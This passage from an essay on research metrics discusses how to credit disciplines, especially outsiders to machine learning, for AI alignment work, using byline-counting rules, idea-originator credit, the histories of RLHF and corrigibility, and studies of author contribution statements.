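Outsiders get most of the credit under all these rules, so the choice of rule does not change the main conclusion. Library and information science is still the largest single contributor, well ahead of computer science. The same results could therefore be used to defend the field's importance, because no other discipline contributes as much, or to criticize it, because most of the work comes from outside. Alignment could easily show a similar pattern, with machine learning as the largest discipline but with less than half the credit.

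The outsider share also varies widely by topic. Vakkari and colleagues found that outsiders alone wrote 73% of the articles on information retrieval (how search systems find documents) and 69% of those on scientific communication, but only 17% of those on library services. The two topics that outsiders dominate made up 60% of the articles. If the journals had published more about library services, the overall outsider share would have been lower without anyone changing discipline. A tally of alignment papers will likewise depend on how many are, say, experiments on language models and how many are philosophical essays.

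### Long company bylines

Because company bylines are long, the choice between full and fractional counting matters more in AI than in most fields. Google's Gemini 2.5 paper, with 3,295 authors, is an extreme case, though it describes a product rather than alignment research. Under full counting, it weighs as much as 659 five-author papers. Under fractional counting, it weighs as much as one, and each of its authors gets 0.0003 of a credit. Under modified fractional counting with *k* = 2, it weighs as much as about 26.

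More ordinary bylines can also dominate a tally. A collection might contain one company paper by 200 people, 20 of them outsiders, and 100 single-author forum posts, 40 of them by outsiders. Full counting gives an outsider share of 20%, mostly because the company paper accounts for two thirds of the credits. Fractional counting gives 40%, and the company paper hardly affects it. The *k* = 2 version gives 36%.

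Full counting lets one employer's hiring decide the result for the whole field, while fractional counting gives someone who spent a year on the company paper a two-hundredth of the credit that someone else gets for a single post. A coder who wants to know about people could count each person once, however many papers they have written. This would stop prolific authors from dominating the result, but a company with a long byline still could.

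### Papers signed by a company

Some papers have no individual authors to share the credit. *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (Gans, 2026) describes an October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers as "written by OpenAI". A company has no degree or field of training, so a discipline rule cannot classify it.

The simplest way to handle such papers, and alignment posts signed only by a team, is to drop them. This assumes that the people behind them have the same mix of disciplines as everyone else in the tally. Coding them all as machine learning confuses people's employer with their discipline. A coder could also estimate the mix from the company's statements about its staff. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine-learning experience when they joined, so its papers might get an outsider value of 0.5, although the people on a particular paper could have a quite different mix.

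The effect of papers that list only a company as author depends on how many there are. If 80 papers have named authors and a fractional outsider share of 30%, and another 20 list only a company, dropping those 20 leaves the share at 30%. Coding them all as insiders lowers it to 24%, coding them all as outsiders raises it to 44%, and coding each as 0.5 gives 34%. Publishing the range from 24% to 44% is more honest than choosing one of these figures without disclosing the choice.

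Signing as a company also changes a paper's weight under full counting. If a company replaces a list of 200 names with its own, the weight falls from 200 to 1, although the same people did the work. Under fractional counting the weight is 1 either way. Strauss and colleagues sort papers by institution, so they could give OpenAI the whole credit for a paper signed only "OpenAI". Anyone sorting by discipline would need the company to name the people who did the work.

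## Crediting whoever had the idea

The idea-originator rule credits whoever first proposed a paper's idea, even if that person is not listed in the byline. First-author, last-author, full and fractional counting credit only people who are listed there.

The best argument for this rule is that a byline can leave out the outsiders we want to count. Suppose an economist writes a forum post describing a new way to check an AI system's answers, and ten machine-learning specialists read it, implement the method and publish a paper. Every byline rule gives the paper an outsider share of 0%, because the economist is not an author. The idea-originator rule gives it 100%, which is the right answer if the question is where alignment's ideas come from. This pattern could be common if outsiders lack the skills or computing power to run large experiments but notice things that specialists miss.

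The coder also has to decide whether to count papers or ideas, because many papers can develop the same idea. Suppose that 15 of 20 papers develop RLHF, that RLHF came from insiders, and that the other five papers each develop a different idea from an outsider. Outsiders then get 25% of the credit if the coder counts papers (5 of 20), but 83% if the coder counts each idea once (5 of 6). Counting ideas fits the argument for the rule better, though it gives a minor suggestion as much weight as RLHF.

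### What "having the idea" means

A coder who credits "whoever had the idea" might mean the person who conceived a particular paper, the person who first published the idea, or the person who got the field to take it up. These could easily be three people from three disciplines. In the invented example, the leader of the ten specialists may have conceived the paper, while the economist got people interested in the idea. If a psychologist had published the same scheme in 1995 and nobody had noticed, the psychologist would have been first.

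Strictly speaking, the idea originator is the psychologist. But someone who wants to know which disciplines start alignment projects would do better to look for whoever conceived each paper, and a funder may care most about who changed what other researchers worked on. The coder should choose one meaning and keep to it, because a coder who switches between them can credit an outsider for almost any paper.

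### The available evidence

Authors seldom explain who had the idea for a paper. The most direct evidence is a contribution statement, a note listing what each author did. Many journals use a standard list of roles called CRediT, which includes "conceptualization". That role can identify who conceived the paper, but the statement covers only the authors and doesn't show whether they got the idea from someone else.

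Acknowledgements rarely fill that gap. *Dissecting the Gender Divide* (Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano, 2025) covers papers from seven open-access journals, with more than 20,000 authors and 60,000 people thanked in acknowledgements. It sorts the reasons for thanks into analysis, materials, writing and discussion. It has no category for conceiving the research because acknowledgements don't usually mention it. A coder who reads that someone provided "helpful discussion" can't tell whether that person supplied the central idea or recommended a reference.

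Kusumegi and colleagues also found that when highly cited and less cited researchers collaborated, the highly cited ones were more likely to be authors. An outsider with few citations may therefore be more likely to be acknowledged instead. Kusumegi and colleagues mention Mary Tsingou, who programmed one of the first computer experiments in physics, which revealed unexpected behaviour. The resulting 1955 paper names her only in its acknowledgements. The idea-originator rule would have corrected this only if the coder counted the program as part of the idea.

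Citations show which earlier work the authors knew about and chose to mention. They may cite the best-known version of an idea instead of the first, and if they got the idea from a conversation, there is often nothing to cite. A citation can also name a company, which has no discipline, so a coder who stopped at the citation couldn't code the originator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for instance, cites "OpenAI, 2022" as its example of RLHF applied to language models.

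A dated forum post is good evidence that someone had an idea by that date, although someone else may have had it earlier. Relying on posts also favours people who write in public over those who talk to colleagues in an office.

Interviews and recollections can recover ideas that nobody wrote down at the time, but people forget, and they may have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and describes background views he already held in 2015. He wrote the post partly to answer the charge that this research had done more harm than good. It is probably better evidence of his motives than of who first suggested the method.

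### RLHF and its possible starting points

The best-known early paper on RLHF is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). Its six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving the programs the score they would normally learn to maximise.

A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices by scoring the clips. The program then learned by trial and error to behave in ways the reward model scored highly. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

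The reward model's scores predict people's choices through this formula:

probability of preferring clip A to clip B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* and *b* are the total scores of the two clips. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will prefer A. Christiano and colleagues took the formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They describe it as a special case of a rule that the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard used to model choice.

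They did not present the rest of the method as new either. They acknowledged that others had considered the basic approach, and cited ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They followed the approach Riad Akrour and colleagues had used in 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking for feedback closely resembled one that Aaron Wilson and colleagues had published in 2012. Those earlier experiments were much simpler. Akrour's relied on hand-designed features, and Wilson's used simulated human judgements. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

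*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) is an even earlier candidate. It proposed a framework for training a program through a person's evaluations of what it does. Knox and Stone both worked in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. According to a project page there, TAMER learns to predict the person's reward and picks the action it expects to earn the most immediate reward. The page also contrasts TAMER with past approaches to learning from human reward, so the search could go back further.

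After 2017, RLHF moved to language models. A textbook chapter on the publisher Manning's website dates the start of this work to 2019. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) is a well-known example. Its byline, as cited in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), has nine names, with Nisan Stiennon first and Christiano last. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train InstructGPT in 2022. Christiano is the only person on all three bylines (2017, 2020 and 2022), and Filan (2021) says in the introduction to a podcast interview that Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano is therefore a strong candidate for the person who got the field to adopt RLHF.

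| Starting point | What was new | Originator |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Estimating scores from paired comparisons | Bradley and Terry |
| 2008 | TAMER's learned model of a person's reward | Knox and Stone |
| 2011–2012 | Learning behaviour from people's preferences | Akrour and colleagues |
| 2017 | Scaling the method up to deep reinforcement learning | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2020 | Training a language model to summarise text | Stiennon and colleagues |
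| 2022 | Training GPT-3 to follow instructions | Ouyang and colleagues |

If a coder traces RLHF back to Bradley and Terry, it is a contribution from statistics, which many coders would place outside machine learning. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's intellectual foundations to attempts to quantify human values and to behavioural economics, as well as to reinforcement learning. If the coder starts with Knox and Stone or with Akrour, RLHF is an insider contribution, at least if all of computing counts as inside the field. For work from 2017 onwards, the answer depends on which team members the coder credits.

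The case of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shows how much that last choice can matter. An official biography from Business Roundtable, an American business association, calls Amodei "the co-inventor" of RLHF. The description has some basis, since Amodei is the last author of the 2017 paper and a co-author of the 2020 one. But the biography doesn't name the other inventors or mention earlier work, and such biographies usually flatter their subjects. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, while Christiano's is in learning theory. If the coder goes by doctorate and counts learning theory as machine learning, crediting Christiano alone gives an outsider share of 0%, and splitting the credit between the two gives 50%.

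The acknowledgements of the 2017 paper thank nine people for reading drafts, as well as the two companies and the contractors who compared clips, but they don't mention who had the idea. Two of the nine readers, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had co-written one of the ten earlier papers on learning from ratings or rankings. A coder could discover this only by checking the references.

### Corrigibility

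Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a system pursuing a goal normally has reason to resist changes to that goal. They write that they "introduce the notion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, also presents corrigibility as a new problem area in its announcement *New paper* (2014).

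Soares and colleagues credit Stephen Omohundro with the argument that almost any intelligent agent will tend to protect its goals, and also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main solution they examine is a version of utility indifference, a technique from the paper's fourth author, Stuart Armstrong. It adjusts an agent's goals so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. They prove that their version fails in an important way, because the agent would not accept even the smallest loss to make sure that any new systems it builds also obey the button.

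"Corrigibility" does not explain where the term came from. In May 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the paper's third author, asked on Facebook for name suggestions, and Robert Miles replied with "Corrigible Reasoning". Years later Yudkowsky remembered coining the word and questioned the credit to Miles, until another researcher found the old comment. Yudkowsky then agreed that Miles had invented the word, but added that naming a concept is different from inventing it. The dated comment corrected Yudkowsky's memory, but it could not show who first thought of the concept, which people at MIRI had already been discussing.

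A coder could therefore credit Miles for the word, Yudkowsky or a larger group at MIRI for the concept, Omohundro for the underlying worry, or Armstrong for the proposed solution. First-author counting would credit only Nate Soares. A reference list can also omit a contributor. Koen Holtman, who works on AI policy, asked for Armstrong's missing name to be added to a draft's reference for the 2015 paper, pointing out that Armstrong came up with indifference methods.

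Corrigibility is a better example than RLHF of outsiders supplying ideas for specialists. Three of the 2015 authors worked at a non-profit institute and Armstrong listed an Oxford philosophy address, though coding them by training might give a different result. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to construct goals that accept updates and tests it in simple simulated worlds and on language models. Counting by byline would credit the 2026 team, while the idea-originator rule would credit someone from 2015 or earlier.

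### Outsiders to the main institutions

Some researchers think this pattern still holds. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that almost everyone producing important new concepts about advanced AI has little connection to the part of the field with most of the money and jobs. By that part he means most company safety teams, and organisations and funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. His examples of outsiders include Janus and nostalgebraist, pseudonymous writers who analyse language models in terms of personas, and MIRI's former agent foundations team, which studied the theory of goal-directed systems.

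These people are outside certain institutions, but not necessarily outside machine learning. A machine-learning engineer who blogs independently would be an outsider in Ngo's sense, but a coder sorting people by discipline would count them as an insider. The reverse would be true of a biologist on Anthropic's safety team. So even if Ngo's argument is correct, it doesn't show that other disciplines supply most of the ideas. It does suggest that a coder who reads only company papers will miss many of them.

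Ngo gives examples instead of a count, and some commenters on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* disagreed with the examples. One doubted that the work on personas had produced anything of value, while another thought it had probably helped guide later experiments. The idea-originator rule needs a list of ideas worth crediting, and researchers may disagree about that list before they consider who originated each idea.

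Ngo also argues in the post that concepts such as corrigibility and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) didn't fit the way machine-learning researchers used to think. As Ngo remembers it, Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, began to take situational awareness seriously after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk there. If so, Cotra helped the field take up an idea, and no byline would record that contribution.

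### Choosing where to stop

One objection to crediting whoever had the idea is that several people often have similar ideas independently. Five of the ten earlier papers that Christiano and colleagues cite appeared in 2011 or 2012, so several groups were working on learning from human judgements at about the same time. The dates don't show whether they influenced each other. Crediting only the first to publish could give one group all the credit for being a few months ahead.

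It is even harder to say who got the field to take up an idea, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the discussion of Christiano's 2023 post, one commenter argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which the commenter believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Another comment argued that RLHF was not inevitable, because Anthropic was the only other lab focused on AI capabilities that had set up its own version before ChatGPT came out.

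Independent discovery complicates a disciplinary tally only when the discoverers came from different disciplines, and the coder can then divide the credit among them. If they were all computer scientists, the outsider share is the same whichever of them gets the credit.

Fame also causes errors, because people tend to credit the best-known person associated with an idea. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect. A coder who searches for the inventor of RLHF is more likely to find Amodei's biography than Akrour's papers. Histories can add to the problem when their writers work backwards from a later success. The chapter from Manning, for example, deliberately concentrates on recent work that led to ChatGPT. The effect on the outsider share is hard to predict, since some famous people in alignment trained in machine learning and others, like Amodei, did not.

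The most serious objection is that the coder picks the starting point. A coder who wants to show that alignment depends on outsiders can trace RLHF to statisticians and psychologists in the 1950s, while one who wants to show the opposite can stop at Akrour. Going further back usually favours outsiders, because machine learning is young and borrowed much of its mathematics. The rule also gives no credit for making an idea work, which was the main achievement of the 2017 paper.

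Defenders of the rule can reply that a written stopping point removes much of this freedom, provided the coder adopts it before looking up anyone's discipline. For example, the coder could credit the earliest publication that describes the whole method, regardless of where its parts came from. For RLHF, the whole method might mean learning a model of human judgements and then using reinforcement learning to train a system to score well on it. That definition excludes Bradley and Terry. TAMER is borderline because it uses only the immediate reward and ignores how an action affects later ones. But RLHF counts as a contribution from computing whether the coder stops at TAMER or at Akrour's work.

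A simpler version credits whichever earlier work the authors say they followed, or the authors themselves if they name none. This would credit Akrour and colleagues for the method in the 2017 paper, and Soares and colleagues for the notion of corrigibility. It is easy to apply, but it takes credit from authors who acknowledge earlier work and rewards those who don't.

It also helps to have several coders apply the rule separately and compare their answers. Where they disagree, the idea may have no clear originator, and the tally can divide the credit or report a range. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the coders relied on the same popular history, so at least one should search the older literature.

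## What is known about who does what in a research team

Anyone who credits the first author, the last author or everyone equally is guessing how the team divided its work. Researchers have checked such guesses against authors' estimates, evidence of who wrote the code and text, and statements about who had the ideas. Most of the papers they studied came from ordinary academic science, so the results apply to alignment teams only by analogy.

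### How much work authors claim

Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, analysed 46,910 percentage claims by 5,547 people who applied for Canadian doctoral scholarships or postdoctoral fellowships between 2016 and 2021. Applicants had to list their publications and estimate their share of the total work on each, choosing from ranges such as 71–80%. The analysis mostly uses the middle of each range.

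On two-author papers, first authors claimed 79% of the work on average and second authors claimed 49%. On three-author papers, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%. The share an applicant claimed depended much more on their place in the byline than on the number of authors. Claims dropped steeply after the first author and then levelled off, and on papers with four or more authors the last author claimed more than the second-to-last.

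These averages add up to 128% for two authors and 155% for three, so applicants overstated their share of the work. The three-author averages become 50%, 26% and 24% when scaled to add up to 100%.

Donner and Vincent-Lamarre compared the claims with seven counting methods, five of which appear in the table below. The rank correlation would be 1 if a method ranked all the claims correctly and 0 if its ranking was unrelated to the claims. The "rule of thirds" comes from a German research funder and gives a third of the credit to the first author, a third to the last, and a third shared among everyone in between.

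| Method | Rank correlation with claims | Average error (percentage points) | Shares on a three-author paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.40 | 32.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Rule of thirds | 0.66 | 29.6 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Arithmetic | 0.64 | 25.8 | 50%, 33%, 17% |
| Harmonic | 0.75 | 22.7 | 55%, 27%, 18% |
| Geometric | 0.75 | 20.2 | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| Applicants' claims, scaled to 100% | – | – | 50%, 26%, 24% |

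Equal shares fitted worst and geometric counting best. The order was much the same in health research, natural science and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre conclude that people should stop using full counting and equal fractional counting, since both treat co-authors as equal contributors.

Geometric counting may lead partly because authors overstate their contributions. It gives first authors more than the other formulas do, so it comes closer to their inflated claims. When the claims for three-author papers are scaled, harmonic shares differ from them by about 4 percentage points on average, geometric shares by about 6 and equal shares by 11. But scaling is accurate only if everyone exaggerates in the same proportion. If first authors exaggerate more than their colleagues, the true division is more equal than 50–26–24.

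The applicants were also all early in their careers. A doctoral student who is listed last is probably not the supervisor, so we can learn little from the data about senior last authors. The rule of thirds might have done better if professors had answered too. Nobody asked the co-authors for their own estimates. The question was about the amount of work, which is a poor guide to the value of an idea that took little time.

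An equal split gives first authors too little credit and most others too much, but in a disciplinary tally these errors cancel out if outsiders are spread evenly along the byline. Suppose each paper in a set has three authors, one of them an outsider. If the outsider always comes first, an equal split gives outsiders a 33% share, while the scaled claims give them 50%. If the outsider always comes second, an equal split still gives 33%, while the scaled claims give 26%. If outsiders take each place equally often, both methods give 33%. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre mention a similar pattern for countries, where the choice of method changes citation scores more than publication totals.

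A coder who prefers equal shares should therefore check where outsiders appear in the author order. The tally probably understates their work if most are first authors and overstates it if most are middle authors. Full counting has the same weakness within each paper.

### Who writes the code

Much alignment research requires programming experiments on language models. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked about 139,000 papers to their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They trained a model to match authors with GitHub accounts, then studied 19,900 papers with three to eleven authors. About 94% of the 139,000 papers came from Papers with Code, a site that mostly covered machine learning, so this is probably the closest of these studies to alignment research.

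They found that 69.8% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. The papers had 4.8 authors on average, so these rates imply that about two thirds of the people who contributed code were first authors, about a quarter were middle authors and the rest were last authors.

Counting first authors is therefore a fairly good way to find whoever built the experiment. Counting last authors works badly, as one would expect if they mainly supervise. Counting corresponding authors is not much better, because only 29.7% of them contributed code.

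The measure is crude because it counts everyone who made at least one saved change to the code equally, whether they corrected a single line or wrote all the rest. If several people wrote the code but one of them uploaded it, only the uploader is counted.

Some programmers don't appear in the byline. On 28.6% of the papers, at least one person who had worked on the code matched none of the authors. But when Brown and colleagues checked 200 of these people by hand, only 39% were clearly not authors. Another 30.5% seemed to be authors whom the model had failed to match, and the rest had too little information on their profiles to tell. The true share of papers with an unlisted programmer must therefore be lower than 28.6%, perhaps much lower.

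If most of these unlisted programmers trained in computing, as seems likely, a tally of authors slightly overstates the outsiders' part in the work.

### Technical and conceptual work

Research involves technical work, such as programming, running experiments and analysing data, and conceptual work, such as choosing the question and explaining why the results matter. A team may divide these tasks between different people, and a single ranking of authors by importance then cannot show who did what.

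*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, by Lulin Yang, Jiaxin Pei and Lingfei Wu, estimates who wrote what in about 731,000 papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between 1991 and 2023. The estimates are based on the papers' files in LaTeX, a typesetting system that scientists use for papers with a lot of mathematics. LaTeX users often define macros, which are personal shortcuts for symbols or phrases they type frequently, and reuse them for years. If a macro in a joint paper also appeared in one author's earlier papers, Yang, Pei and Wu attributed it to that author.

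First authors concentrated on technical sections, such as methods and results. Last authors put more of their effort into conceptual sections (introductions, discussions and conclusions). An author who worked on one conceptual section was also likely to work on another, and the same was true of technical sections.

These are shares of each author's own writing. A last author who writes only a few lines, all in the introduction, counts as fully focused on conceptual work, even if the first author wrote the rest of the introduction. The result therefore doesn't show that last authors write most of the conceptual sections.

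Macros are also an uncertain guide to who wrote how much of a paper. In the study's example, a paper by Huber and Lindner contains 8 macros from Huber's earlier work and 40 from Lindner's, so Lindner gets five sixths of the credit. But Lindner had used 195 different macros in 48 papers, while Huber had used only 26 in 42 papers. Lindner may have written more of the joint paper, or may just use more macros in general.

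The method did reasonably well when compared with the contribution statements of about 1,270 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Of the people it identified as writers, 88% were credited with writing in the statements (precision). It found 69% of all the people credited with writing (recall). It would miss people who wrote plain text and no mathematics, and these might include many of the philosophers and social scientists on an alignment paper.

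A check against actual editing gave a much weaker result. Yang, Pei and Wu obtained the histories of two papers from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, and counted each author's edits by hand. Across only 14 authors, the counts had a correlation of 0.50 with Yang, Pei and Wu's estimates (p = 0.07), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. In an earlier version of the paper, *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), Pei, Yang and Wu reported a rank correlation of 0.6 and called it significant. Two papers are too few to show whether the estimates match actual editing.

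Pei and colleagues also warn that the method may underrate junior authors, who have few earlier papers to match against, and overrate senior ones. That could exaggerate how much last authors write, although it doesn't obviously explain why they favour introductions.

*Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (Li, Zhang and Larivière, 2023) reviews earlier studies of contribution statements, which also found that younger researchers did more of the technical work and senior researchers more of the conceptual work. First authors had the most roles, followed by last authors, and middle authors had far fewer.

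If alignment teams work like this, first-author and last-author counts measure different things. If outsiders have 30% of the credit by last author but 10% by first author, they may be shaping projects that machine-learning specialists carry out. The opposite result would suggest that specialists choose the projects and outsiders do the experiments. Formulas that give each author less credit than the one before make these two cases harder to tell apart.

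### Who has the ideas

Last authors may frame a paper without having had its idea. The journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS) are a more direct source, because they require authors to state who did what. From 2007 to 2015, one of the standard tasks was "conceived and designed the experiments". In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the authors credited with this task "thought leaders" and count them in about 141,600 papers.

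On average, the statements credited 54% of a paper's authors with conceiving and designing the work. On two-author papers, three quarters of the statements credited both. The real figures are probably a little higher, since Zhao and colleagues left out papers on which every author did everything.

Zhao and colleagues don't break the figure down by place in the byline, but their averages imply that many of these people are middle authors. The papers had about 7.1 authors each. Allowing for the fact that larger teams credited a smaller proportion of their members, about 3.3 authors conceived the average paper. At most two of them were the first and last authors, so at least 1.3 were middle authors, or roughly a quarter of all middle authors. They also cite a 2017 study by Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler, which found that middle authors were increasingly responsible for generating ideas.

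Ecologists have given similar answers. *Author contributions to ecological publications* divides middle authors into two groups. The first mostly edited the paper and collected and analysed data. The second had a wide range of roles, including conceiving the project and being the paper's main writer, and some of its members led or funded the research.

This counts against any rule that assumes ideas come only from the ends of the byline. It also makes the idea-originator rule hard to apply, because a statement that credits half the team doesn't show who thought of the idea first. The PLOS wording adds to the problem by combining conceiving an experiment with designing it, so a statistician who joined later and worked out how many patients to recruit could reasonably claim the task. A coder can divide the credit equally among everyone named, but when that is half the authors, the result may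 not differ much from dividing it among all of them.

PLOS ONE switched in 2016 to CRediT, which has 14 roles. CRediT defines "conceptualization" as having ideas or shaping the overall research goals, and has a separate role for designing methods. Li and colleagues compared about 198,000 PLOS ONE articles from before and after the switch. Slightly fewer authors claimed conceptualization than had claimed the corresponding task under the old system, but claims varied with byline position in nearly the same way. A coder could therefore combine old and new statements when counting who conceived the research. Combining statements about writing would be riskier, because far more middle authors claim CRediT's "review and editing" role than claimed to have written the paper under the old system.

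### How accurate contribution statements are

All this depends on authors describing their roles honestly and consistently. *Beyond authorship* (2025) points out that editors struggle to check these descriptions. A supervisor may fill in the form for everyone, and a team may give a colleague an extra role to justify listing them as an author. Li and colleagues suspect that teams sometimes use "review and editing" this way for people who did little else.

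The design of the form also changes the answers. In a randomised trial, *Quantification of Authors' Contributions and Eligibility for Authorship*, some authors answered yes or no to a list of contributions and others rated how much they had contributed to each. Under the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, 64.7% of the authors who got the yes-or-no form did not qualify for authorship, compared with 13.8% of those who got the rating form.

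The two groups were randomly assigned, so such a large gap between them must come mostly from the form. The trial's abstract suggests that ratings may be more accurate, but people might also find it easier to claim a small contribution than to answer a plain yes. Without an independent record of what each person did, it is hard to tell which form was more accurate.

The same problem affects estimates of honorary authorship, the practice of listing people who did too little to qualify as authors. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* combines 15 surveys in which researchers reported what their co-authors had contributed. The average rate was 51% under the medical editors' criteria. Part of that may come from the forms, and some from the criteria, which require every author to help write or revise the paper. A programmer who ran all the experiments but did neither would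 not qualify.

Even an honest contribution statement leaves out how much each person did. Sauermann and Haeussler compared statements with bylines on more than 12,000 articles and often found mismatches, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*. The statements described types of work but didn't explain which contributions mattered most to the project. They also gave little information about effort, which was a particular problem when several authors had the same role.

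If a contribution statement credits a psychologist and three machine-learning specialists with conceptualization, a coder who splits the credit equally will assign 25% of the idea to outsiders. But the statement would look the same whether the psychologist proposed the whole project or made one suggestion at a meeting.

Contribution statements therefore show who took part in a task better than they show how much each person did. Combining them with the byline may help, because the order of names often gives some indication of effort. Errors in the statements also make it harder to judge other methods. Yang, Pei and Wu checked their LaTeX estimates against the statements, so some of the apparent errors in the estimates may be errors in the statements.

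### Contribution statements in AI papers

None of these studies looked at company alignment teams, and their methods would be hard to use there. Brown and colleagues needed public code, and AI companies keep much of theirs private. The study's limit of eleven authors would also exclude the 20-author InstructGPT paper. The LaTeX method requires a record of earlier papers, which many company engineers don't have. Three quarters of the PLOS papers were in clinical medicine or biomedical research, where one group may run a laboratory for decades and roles are more settled.

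Very long bylines are a problem even for researchers with good contribution data. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) covers 117,211 papers with CRediT statements but leaves out any with more than 100 contributors, because collaborations that large may not work like typical teams.

A better test would use the contribution statements in alignment papers. The coder would calculate the share of outsiders among the people who conceived each paper, then check which byline rule comes closest to that share. Several recent AI papers have statements that would allow this, although none is mainly about alignment.

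*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has one of the clearest contribution statements, which names 17 people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conceptualized the project, with help from Cozmin Ududec and Magda Dubois. Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz built the agents and led the analysis of their logs. Counting only first authors would credit Kirgis, who also helped draft the paper, but none of the four people who worked on the concept. Splitting credit equally among all 17 would give those four 24% between them, and each would get no more than someone who only reviewed the agents' papers.

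The team behind the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, divided its work less neatly. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) credits all three joint first authors with core ideas. Yutaro Yamada and Robert Tjarko Lange also wrote central parts of the code, ran experiments and led the writing. Splitting the credit for this paper among the joint first authors would capture much of both the conceptual and the technical work.

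A later paper on the same system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), has a separate entry for conceiving the original idea and building the first working version. This entry is unusually helpful for the idea-originator rule because it distinguishes the start of the project from the later coding and experiments.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) has a CRediT table that lists the authors in byline order. The table credits the first author, the last author and some in between with conceptualization. A coder could compare this directly with the PLOS results, but it would take many such papers to show whether AI teams follow the same pattern.

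Contribution statements for large projects can be much less useful. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025) is a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. It groups contributors by the part of the project they worked on, such as training methods or data collection, and lists each group alphabetically. Some people belong to several groups, and according to the statement, contributions crossed team boundaries. A coder could identify who worked on post-training, the stage that includes methods like RLHF, but not who had the ideas.

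Alignment researchers could make such tests easier by publishing their own contribution statements. About 22.5% of the 2024 papers in one large database had CRediT roles, according to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, but its list of roles doesn't suit every field. Some of the 21 researchers who tried CRediT for that study couldn't find a clear place for designing a study with human participants, recruiting them or getting ethical approval. A psychologist on an alignment team might well do those jobs. A statement in the authors' own words would record them better, but it would make papers harder to compare.

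## Classifying people who changed fields or taught themselves

Even if a contribution statement described everyone's work perfectly, the coder would still have to decide each person's discipline. In alignment, this is often harder than working out who did what, because many of the people on the bylines trained in one subject and now work in another, and some have no degree.

A discipline rule can use people's descriptions of themselves as well as their degrees, jobs and publication records. It can also split a person between disciplines, counting them as, say, half a physicist and half a machine-learning researcher. Under any rule, the share of outsiders also depends on which disciplines the coder counts as home.

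### A narrow or a broad home discipline

The home discipline can be machine learning alone or, more broadly, all of computer science, statistics and mathematics. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) uses the broader definition, following earlier studies that call these three the "native" disciplines of AI.

The narrow version fits the usual argument about alignment better, since that argument is about machine-learning specialists. A number theorist may know no more about training neural networks than a psychologist does. But the narrow version is hard to apply to degrees, because many machine-learning researchers have doctorates in computer science. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has one, according to a Stanford HAI biography. It can be classified as machine learning only because his research at the time is known to have been on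 robotics and reinforcement learning. A coder using the narrow version therefore has to look up what every computer scientist worked on.

The broad version saves that work, but it counts pure mathematicians and complexity theorists as insiders, even though they are among the newcomers UK AISI hopes to attract. A theoretical physicist is an outsider under both versions, but the broad one counts someone who wrote a thesis on databases as an insider, although the physicist may know more of the relevant mathematics.

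Gargiulo and colleagues have doubts about the word "native". They collected about 1.09 million papers from 1970 to 2017 that mention AI terms, and 48% had appeared in journals or conferences outside the three disciplines. Before 1988 the papers came from many fields, including engineering, philosophy and psychology. They then became more concentrated in computer science, mathematics and statistics until 2010, when they began to spread out again. The boundary therefore describes AI in 2010 better than AI in 1975, and anyone tallying decades of work may need to move it.

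Everyone inside the narrow home discipline is also inside the broad one. If nothing else changes, the outsider share is therefore at least as high under the narrow definition as under the broad one, and a coder who calculates both has a range for that share.

### Degrees

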